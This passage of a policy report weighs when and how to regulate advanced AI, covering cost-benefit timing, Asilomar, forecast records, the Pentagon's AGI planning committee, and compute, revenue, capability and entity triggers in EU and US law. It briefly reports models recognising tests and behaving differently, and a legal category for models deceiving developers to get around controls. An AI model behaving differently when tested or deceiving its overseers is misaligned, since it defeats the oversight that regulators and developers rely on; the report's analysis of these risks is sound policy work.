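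*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

The figures in the following table are invented. They assume a loss of $100 billion and a 10% chance that the capability arrives too soon.

| Act | Share of loss averted | Extra cost | Expected saving | Net gain | Pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2% | $0.02 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.18 billion | 1% |
| Dormant rule | 10% | $0.3 billion | $1 billion | $0.7 billion | 3% |
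| Duties today | 20% | $3 billion | $2 billion | –$1 billion | 15% |

On these figures, planning and the dormant rule are worthwhile and the duties are not. If *p* were 20%, the duties would gain $1 billion, but the dormant rule would gain $1.7 billion. The duties gain more than the dormant rule only when *p* exceeds 27%. Someone can therefore agree that the duties would do more good than harm and still have reason to prefer a dormant rule.

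However, the duties in the last row range from reporting break-ins to licensing every general-purpose model. If a duty's cost is low enough, it can be worthwhile at a small *p* even if it averts only a small share of the loss.

The value of *p* depends on how fast a government works as well as how fast AI improves. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of the high-risk duties will first apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. A legislature that slow would have to start work now on rules for a danger it expected in five years. Planning and dormant rules help partly because they shorten this delay.

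The formula is least useful for the largest dangers. If *L* were $10 trillion, the duties in the table would be worth their cost whenever *p* was above 0.15%. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.1% from one of 1% for an event that has never happened, so two people could enter equally defensible values for *p* and get opposite answers. This is Fry's objection to risk-based regulation, and it is strong for these dangers. The cost of early action could also be much larger than the table assumes if, for example, a rule delayed an important medical treatment. A rule that drove research to a less careful developer might increase the expected loss, which would make *e* negative.

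### What a year of waiting is worth

A government that waits may learn whether the danger is real, and can then avoid the burden of rules it does not need. The calculation so far has left out this benefit.

The duties in the table cost $3 billion and avert $20 billion if the capability arrives. If *p* is raised to 25%, imposing them now has an expected gain of $2 billion. If the government instead spends a year on research that will show for certain whether the capability is coming, there is a 75% chance that it learns the capability is not coming and saves the $3 billion. There is a 25% chance that it learns the capability is coming and imposes the duties a year later, gaining $17 billion if the capability has not arrived before they take effect.

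The outcome depends on how likely it is that a year's delay would be too long if the capability is in fact coming.

| Choice | Expected gain if delay is too long in 20% of such cases | Expected gain if delay is too long in 60% of such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Impose duties now | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Wait for research that is always right | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Wait for research that is right 80% of the time | $2.3 billion | $0.9 billion |

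If research were perfectly reliable, waiting would be better until the chance that the delay is too long reached about 53%. If research is wrong a fifth of the time in either direction, that threshold falls to about 28%. The second figure is the more realistic illustration because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, but both figures depend on invented values for how bad each outcome would be.

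Governments learn from waiting only if somebody is collecting evidence. A government that neither tests models nor requires companies to report incidents would bear the risk of delay and learn little. OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach. So people who want to wait before regulating have good reason to support a few inexpensive duties now, such as reporting incidents and giving testers access, because they would then learn whether further rules are needed.

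### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and change has become slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car that considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem. Car-dependent suburbs and air pollution came later, when governments could do little about the car itself.

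Collingridge thought early decisions were likely to be wrong, so he wanted decision-makers to prefer choices whose errors they could detect quickly and correct easily, rather than always act early. This favours planning and dormant rules over heavy duties, and it favours duties with a fixed review date. It is also a reason for caution about irreversible technical choices. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. A developer can still publish after a government wrongly imposes a six-month delay, but the government can do little about the copies once it has wrongly allowed publication.

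Bengio and colleagues wrote their report for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts. They call their version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

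The two dilemmas overlap, but waiting fails to solve them for different reasons. Collingridge assumed that a technology's effects would eventually become clear, but that by then the technology would be difficult to control. With frontier AI, developers may replace a model before researchers finish studying it, so the evidence can remain behind for as long as progress continues. Bengio and colleagues had this problem with their own report, which used evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later, and the report's account of hacking ability was already out of date.

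They make no policy recommendations, but they describe one way developers have dealt with the dilemma. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards without waiting for proof that the danger was real. This was sensible because the companies could relax the safeguards if later tests were reassuring. This approach is less helpful for deciding whether to release a model at all, since withholding it would give up all its benefits to avoid a danger that might not exist.

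Xavier draws a similar conclusion for governments. He says they should act on the best available evidence, state what they do not know and review their controls every three or six months. A public agency could realistically review its internal rules that often, but a parliament can rarely amend a statute so frequently. A law would therefore have to leave the details to a regulator, which would need enough expert staff to keep up.

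### The Asilomar precedent

Supporters of early rules often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. One worry, though nobody had seen it happen, was that a common gut bacterium might acquire a gene that helped cause cancer and then escape from a laboratory.

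About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They agreed that most research could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Higher-risk work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not easily survive outside the lab. A few experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976, and began to relax them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

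Asilomar is an encouraging example of timing. Scientists acted before any harm occurred, kept the pause short and accepted strict rules that officials could later loosen. The feared accidents did not happen. This does not prove that the precautions prevented them, since the fears may have been exaggerated, but even unnecessary precautions would have done only modest harm.

The first problem with the comparison to AI is enforcement. The National Institutes of Health paid for much of the American research and could withdraw grants from laboratories that broke the guidelines. The biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1975. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products of recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976. By contrast, private companies fund frontier AI, and according to Bengio and colleagues they are investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

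The hazard was also easier to contain and study than AI is. A weakened bacterium stays weak in most conditions, and biologists could test whether it survived outside the laboratory and use the results for the next experiment with the same strain. An AI developer may release a model with different abilities a few months after the last one, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run it elsewhere.

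Asilomar's organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use the new techniques. Much of the concern about advanced AI involves deliberate attacks and rivalry between states, on which Asilomar offers little guidance. It is a better model for agreements among AI developers on precautions against accidents in their own laboratories than for laws meant to restrain attackers or foreign governments.

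### How earlier forecasts fared

Every estimate of *p* depends on a forecast of AI progress, and the early forecasts were far too optimistic. In the late 1950s the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. A government that had prepared for general AI on his schedule would have written its rules for technology very different from today's models.

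More recent forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores that AI would reach by June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best score was about 50%. They expected 57% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the result was 68%. But they slightly overestimated progress on a measure related to safety, how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

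The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in its 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

AI researchers have also revised their long-range forecasts sharply. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A forecast that can change this much in a year is a poor basis for a legal deadline.

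Predictions about the effect of AI on work have more often been too bold than too cautious. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training and hiring them. Reading scans is only part of the job, and a hospital must also deal with liability, equipment and patients. This case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that companies take decades to reorganise around a technology.

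Since about 2021, people's forecasts have tended to underestimate what models can do in tests, and they have often overestimated how quickly those abilities change the world. Which error matters more for security depends on the kind of progress a particular attack requires. Hacking faces few physical barriers, so ability in tests may quickly become a practical danger, and governments should probably raise their estimate of *p*. For biological attacks, the gap between test scores and real harm is likely to be wider, though nobody has good data on its size.

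The direction of past errors doesn't show how fast AI will progress next. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could slow it, they note, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. A rule that works in only one of these cases is risky. A dormant rule copes better than one with a fixed start date, because it takes effect when AI reaches a set capability, however long that takes. This advantage depends on measuring the capability well enough to notice when AI has reached it.

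### Planning in practice: Section 1535

The US Congress has already ordered the Department of Defense to plan for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the same act as the Section 1533 assessment framework, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee, and its members include the second-highest officers of the armed services.

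Congress gave the committee six tasks. The first is to write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems, and reducing their risks, when those systems are "more advanced than any existing" ones. This includes systems that approach or achieve AGI. The committee must also:

- forecast the development of models and other technologies that could lead to AGI, including agents, new kinds of chip and the infrastructure they would need;
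- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
- analyse how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders;
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing such systems, covering human override, resources and measurable goals;
- study the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it.

The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

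Congress did not define AGI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version of the bill had defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The lack of a definition would be a serious defect in a dormant rule, but it matters much less in a planning exercise because the committee can study hacking, deception and automated research without deciding which systems count as AGI.

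The phrase "more advanced than any existing" is hard to plan around because existing systems keep changing. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six days after the deadline for setting up the committee. A policy for systems more advanced than those of December 2025, when the act became law, would already have had to cover it. If the committee instead means systems more advanced than those available when it writes its report, the report will start to go out of date with the next major release. The committee would do better to organise the policy around abilities and the response each one requires, so that officials can still use it when the leading models have changed.

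In the same act, Congress imposed duties where it already knew a good deal about the threat, instead of ordering planning as it did for less familiar dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a required security policy for all the department's AI, covering problems such as corrupted training data and unauthorised access. Another section requires security standards for AI the department buys, which Kraus expects to become binding on contractors. This division makes sense on the timing formula, since early duties do more harm when legislators are likely to design them badly.

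It is less clear that the planning will be good. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) observe that Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget, so the committee must borrow both from elsewhere in the department. It might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are very senior and very busy, so they may pass the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report but leave the difficult disagreements for later. Basumallik and colleagues add that the department has previously used such committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems, so the format can work if the leaders take an interest.

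Basumallik and colleagues found no public material, as of 30 June 2026, showing whether the department had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. The department has no duty to announce either, so the lack of public material is weak evidence of inaction. But without it, outsiders can't judge whether the January report will reflect months of work or a few hurried weeks.

In a March letter, published by his office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. He wanted the committee to consider whether AI could speed up AI research enough to give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect secret development in China. He wrote that the Pentagon should prepare for several possibilities, and did not claim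 to know how fast AI would progress. This is a good argument for planning, because a plan can cover both fast and slow progress and costs far less than duties designed for the fast case.

The department's record with a related office gives some reason for doubt. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office in charge of responsible military AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan. A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because, officials said, other work took priority, including guidance on generative AI.

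This was a separate body from the steering committee, though the official whose organisation runs it also sits on the committee. Both are likely to face the same pressure, because staff who have to deal with current AI tools will find it hard to make time for systems that do not exist yet, particularly when nobody works on those future systems full time. The department's leaders have also made speed their priority. Kraus quotes their AI strategy as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

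Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a more demanding approach in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would change the next year's defence bill to create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Department of Defense. Officials would define tiers of AGI by their most dangerous abilities, run crisis simulations, and write response plans that specify how the department would work with AI developers and computing companies. They would also have to identify any legal powers they lacked to carry out those plans.

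Harrigan's proposal addresses the staffing problem. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in a relevant field, and the department would report each year on how many posts it had filled. It would also have to give the congressional committees measurable benchmarks and explain any it missed. These requirements would make planning more expensive, but that might be worthwhile. In the illustrative table, planning at ten times the assumed cost would still break even at a 10% chance of the capability arriving too soon, and better staff should also produce a more useful plan.

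Neither Section 1535 nor Harrigan's amendment would require a developer to test a model or limit its use inside the company. The committee's policy applies to the Department of Defense, but a dangerous capability may first appear in a private laboratory. The administration has preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The vice president praised that preference when the administration announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry on 29 September 2026, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The department can plan its response to a dangerous model, but unless developers are required to report what they find, it may not learn of the danger in time to use the plan.

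## What a rule for general AI can attach to

A legislature that wanted to make developers report dangerous abilities would first need a trigger, a measurable condition that determines which systems or companies the rule covers. Legislators and researchers have considered four main kinds: the computation used to train a model, its results in tests of dangerous abilities, the size of the company that made it, and the wider system of tools, agents and cloud services in which it works.

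The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that legislators can define "frontier" models too broadly, which burdens fairly harmless ones, or too narrowly. Definitions based on training computation, the most widely used trigger, are now both too broad and too narrow.

### Training computation

A developer trains a language model by feeding text through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights. Engineers estimate the arithmetic this takes with a short formula:

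operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was roughly this size.

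Training computation is a convenient trigger for a rule because the developer can calculate it before training starts, and nobody has to guess what customers will do with the model. For years, models trained with more computation were also reliably more capable.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal concept of a general-purpose model to the EU AI Act, which defines such a model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to do many distinct tasks competently. European Commission guidelines from 2025 add a rough test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Providers in the lower tier must keep technical documentation, inform companies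 that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of training. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the tier because of its test results or its number of users.

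Providers in the upper tier must test their models, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties began in August 2025. The act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

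Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter turns the act's general duties into procedures. For example, signatories must first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, so it has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

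California's SB 1047 would have set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe its two main parts. First, developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Second, they would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages if they failed and harm followed.

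Critics predicted that the bill would cover more and more ordinary models as computation became cheaper. If the price halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in ten years. The bill's supporters therefore added a second condition requiring that the computation cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

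### Why computation became a weaker guide

In the month of the veto, OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model and a much smaller model, o1-mini. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make both reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1 beat other frontier models at mathematics and programming without the enormous increase in training computation that many people had expected. Experts disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1. It almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, which still outperformed many frontier models in those two fields. A few months later, o1-mini's successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both.

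These models also perform better when they use more computation to answer a question. A threshold based on training compute does not count that computation.

Even training computation is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include a failed run that had to be restarted, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. If a model kept learning after release, it would be hard to separate training from use. The hardest case is a large model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the rule covers the new model because it covered the old one, and what to do if human researchers contributed half the idea.

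California's later law, SB 53, counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other training that a developer adds to an existing model. By 2025, industry observers put such later training at 10% to 20% of total training compute, up from about 1%. But SB 53 does not mention the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the Commission's guidelines do count. Two people counting in good faith could therefore reach different totals for the same model, and a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to prefer the lower one.

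Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a computation threshold will miss small, capable models while covering a growing number of large ones that are no longer at the frontier. Regularly updating the threshold would not help if computation had stopped being a good indicator of ability. This is a decisive objection to using computation to measure danger. It is a weaker objection to using a threshold only to identify which companies a regulator should look at first, since the companies with the strongest models have generally also carried out the largest training runs.

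### Three states that add revenue

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is a company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a foundation model, which is a broadly trained model that others can adapt to many tasks. A large frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million, a threshold that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a way to concentrate duties on the biggest companies. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving its research into a subsidiary.

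A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report on each frontier model it releases. Developers that reach only the computation threshold publish a simpler report. The law sets no standard for these documents, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature to change which companies the law covers.

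Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Developers must also give employees a confidential way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53's reporting duty is narrow because most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach of June 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it. A similar breach in Europe would fit more easily into the code of practice's five-day category. Schwab and colleagues summarise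 a comparison of the Californian and EU rules that identified related gaps, such as having no duty to report near misses and no way to add up connected incidents that are each too small to count.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. It also covered some models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) if the computation cost more than $5 million. The final law is closer to California's and has no such ban. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for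 a first violation. The act also creates an oversight office.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as what appears to be a coordinated set, with common definitions and new requirements added by each state. Illinois adds an independent audit, which large frontier developers must commission every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that these companies must also run an anonymous reporting channel, update employees monthly on the concerns they raise, and send summaries to directors every quarter. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

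John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three states and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 for a similar reason. They see it as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and public bodies checking the claims. But they say California still has decisions to get right, including which companies to cover, and they want the state to receive better information about serious incidents.

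These definitions may spread further. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' common framework as the basis for a national standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely follows that framework. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) cautions that the federal government may challenge or override some state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the more demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. This helps explain why the three laws passed, but it also means they may change little at companies that already publish safety frameworks.

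A company's revenue shows how easily it can afford to comply, but is a poor measure of how capable its models are. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If such a company trained a model above 10²⁶ operations while its revenue was still low, California would give it only the lighter duties.

### A classified test of hacking ability

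A trigger based on tested ability comes closest to what regulators worry about. President Donald Trump used one in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires federal agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".

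A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this arrangement leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

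The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials showed it to companies on 4 August, and that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. The government had not published it by mid-October, when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The threshold for hacking ability is also secret, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

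Secrecy is reasonable because a published test would help developers train for it and might show attackers what to look for, but it may leave a smaller company unsure whether its next model will qualify. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports fears that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The scheme is voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows this may not feel free to refuse to take part.

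The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan observes that this excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary review would probably not have bound those companies anyway, but the exclusion also covers American developers of open models.

The framework does address internal deployment. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit employees' access. But officials want to see models that are almost ready for release, and staff may have been using them for weeks by then. If the review of Claude Mythos Preview had ended on the day Anthropic announced the model, it would have begun on 8 March 2026, twelve days after staff started using an early version.

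Ball and Ramakrishnan have a broader objection to triggers based on dangerous abilities. If finding such an ability brings a developer under new rules, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This could do real damage, because regulators and the public still depend on developers for much of what they know about these models. Having the National Security Agency run the test reduces the problem, as long as developers submit their models. A legislature could go further and require every large developer to allow outside testing, whatever its own tests have found.

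Any such test also covers only the abilities it measures. A model could pass the government's hacking test and still be dangerous in biology.

### The company as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead, because they think regulating frontier AI is more like regulating banks than drugs. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a problem inside it can make its financial products risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that AI developers keep changing their models and that a fault in one model can spread to others, for instance when a badly behaved model helps to train or monitor its successor.

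One sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much this year. The figure is only an illustration. Spending changes more slowly than technology and is easier for generalist legislators to follow.

An entity-based rule would also remove the need to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it finds in its systems, and separately on decisions likely to increase the risk substantially. The rule could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as poor vetting of staff or careless handling of a secret training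 method.

SB 53 is only partly entity-based in this sense. It uses revenue to determine which companies have heavier duties, but its main safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a large developer released another model like o1-mini, those duties would probably not apply to it, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover the company's work on it.

A spending trigger is also hard to define. The sample law counts spending on research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to typical human thinking. A company that also builds advertising systems and self-driving cars could dispute which salaries and chips belong in that total, and lawyers would again have to debate what makes an AI system general. This would rarely matter for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars, but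 it could for one near the threshold. Deliberate evasion is less of a worry. A developer might divide its research among several companies, but bank and employment regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers, the split would be easy to notice.

The more serious weakness of a spending rule is that it doesn't cover everyone who can build, modify or steal a model. A small developer with an efficient method can stay below $1 billion. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million in 2024, although that figure excluded earlier research and buying chips. When a large company publishes a model's weights, the rule can govern its decision to publish but doesn't cover the people who later modify the copies. A thief who steals the weights has spent almost nothing on research, so the rule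 can only require the original developer to guard them better.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread well beyond the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to that problem. They write that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Even if such abilities did spread, they would still want separate supervision of the leading companies, because new kinds of danger would probably appear at those companies first.

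### Abilities that come from outside the model

Every trigger discussed so far depends on a regulator being able to find the danger by looking at a model or its developer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a growing share of capability gains comes from elsewhere, and they describe three sources.

The first is extra computation while the model is running. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 4 billion weights. When researchers had it produce many attempts at a problem and repeatedly combine them into better ones, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. By the formula above, training a model of that size on even 36 trillion tokens of text would take only about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold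 for systemic risk.

The second source is the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Others can build systems like this without the original developer's help, and a successful design can spread freely once it is public. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

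The third source is an asset the developer never had, such as classified data on software flaws or pathogens. Few organisations, mostly governments, hold such assets, so outsiders find it very hard to estimate how much an asset adds.

These gains make it harder to treat a single test before release as final. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, which is more practical than asking the most it could do. Developers would then have to test again as new techniques appeared.

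They also propose duties for others besides the model's developer. A company that builds a system much more capable than the model inside it would be responsible for assessing that system. Most companies that use general models would have no such duty, because their products, such as an app for learning French, do not extend what AI can do. Rules for agents could limit what each agent may access and require it to have an identifier, so that investigators can trace its actions. The difficulty is finding the few important systems among the many that companies build.

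Cloud providers might help, because large numbers of agents usually run on rented computers. A provider could check who its customers are, scan for particular kinds of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these checks work best together. A sudden rise in computation might justify looking at specific records if an automatic filter had also detected possible misuse and the customer had no known legitimate purpose. But they acknowledge serious obstacles in privacy law, cost and technology, and doubt that harmful use will always need enough computation to stand out.

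A rough calculation supports that doubt. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. If 100 agents each wrote a million tokens with a 10-billion-weight model, they would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in total. Training the model on 33 trillion tokens would have taken about a million times as many. Reading long documents would add to the agents' total, but that total would still be far below a threshold designed for training runs.

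Goemans and colleagues concede that the model still limits what a system can do, and that most of the striking demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models. They want to add to model-based rules, not replace them. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if some responsibility moved to its customers and to cloud providers. But Google is also a cloud provider, and the evidence about small models doesn't depend on who collected it.

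### Four difficult cases

Four invented cases show how the triggers differ. A start-up that spends $50 million a year trains a small reasoning model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and given enough time to think, the model can hack as well as last year's best model. A large company that spends $5 billion a year still offers a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, although newer and smaller models have overtaken it. A university uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that can redesign viruses but cannot write text or code. A software company that spends $20 million a year downloads a small model and runs 100 copies as a team of agents. A single copy is mediocre at hacking, but the team can break into a corporate network.

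The hacking test in the table examines one copy of a model without extra tools. The system test covers hacking and biology, and gives the testers the same tools, running time and number of copies that a real user has.

| Case | More than 10²⁵ operations (EU) | More than 10²⁶ operations (US states) | Hacking test of the model | More than $1 billion in spending | Test of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
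| Small reasoning model | No | No | Yes, with enough time to think | No | Yes |
| Large outdated model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| University's biological model | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Team of small agents | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three triggers that are easiest to apply cover only the outdated model, which is probably the least dangerous of the four. Running 100 copies of a model does not increase its training computation, so the team of agents is as far below both thresholds as a single copy.

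These cases were chosen to be difficult. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably meet most or all of these conditions. If one of those companies had made the small reasoning model, the spending trigger would have covered that company. The European Commission could also place the model in the upper tier, but only if someone had told it about the model's abilities.

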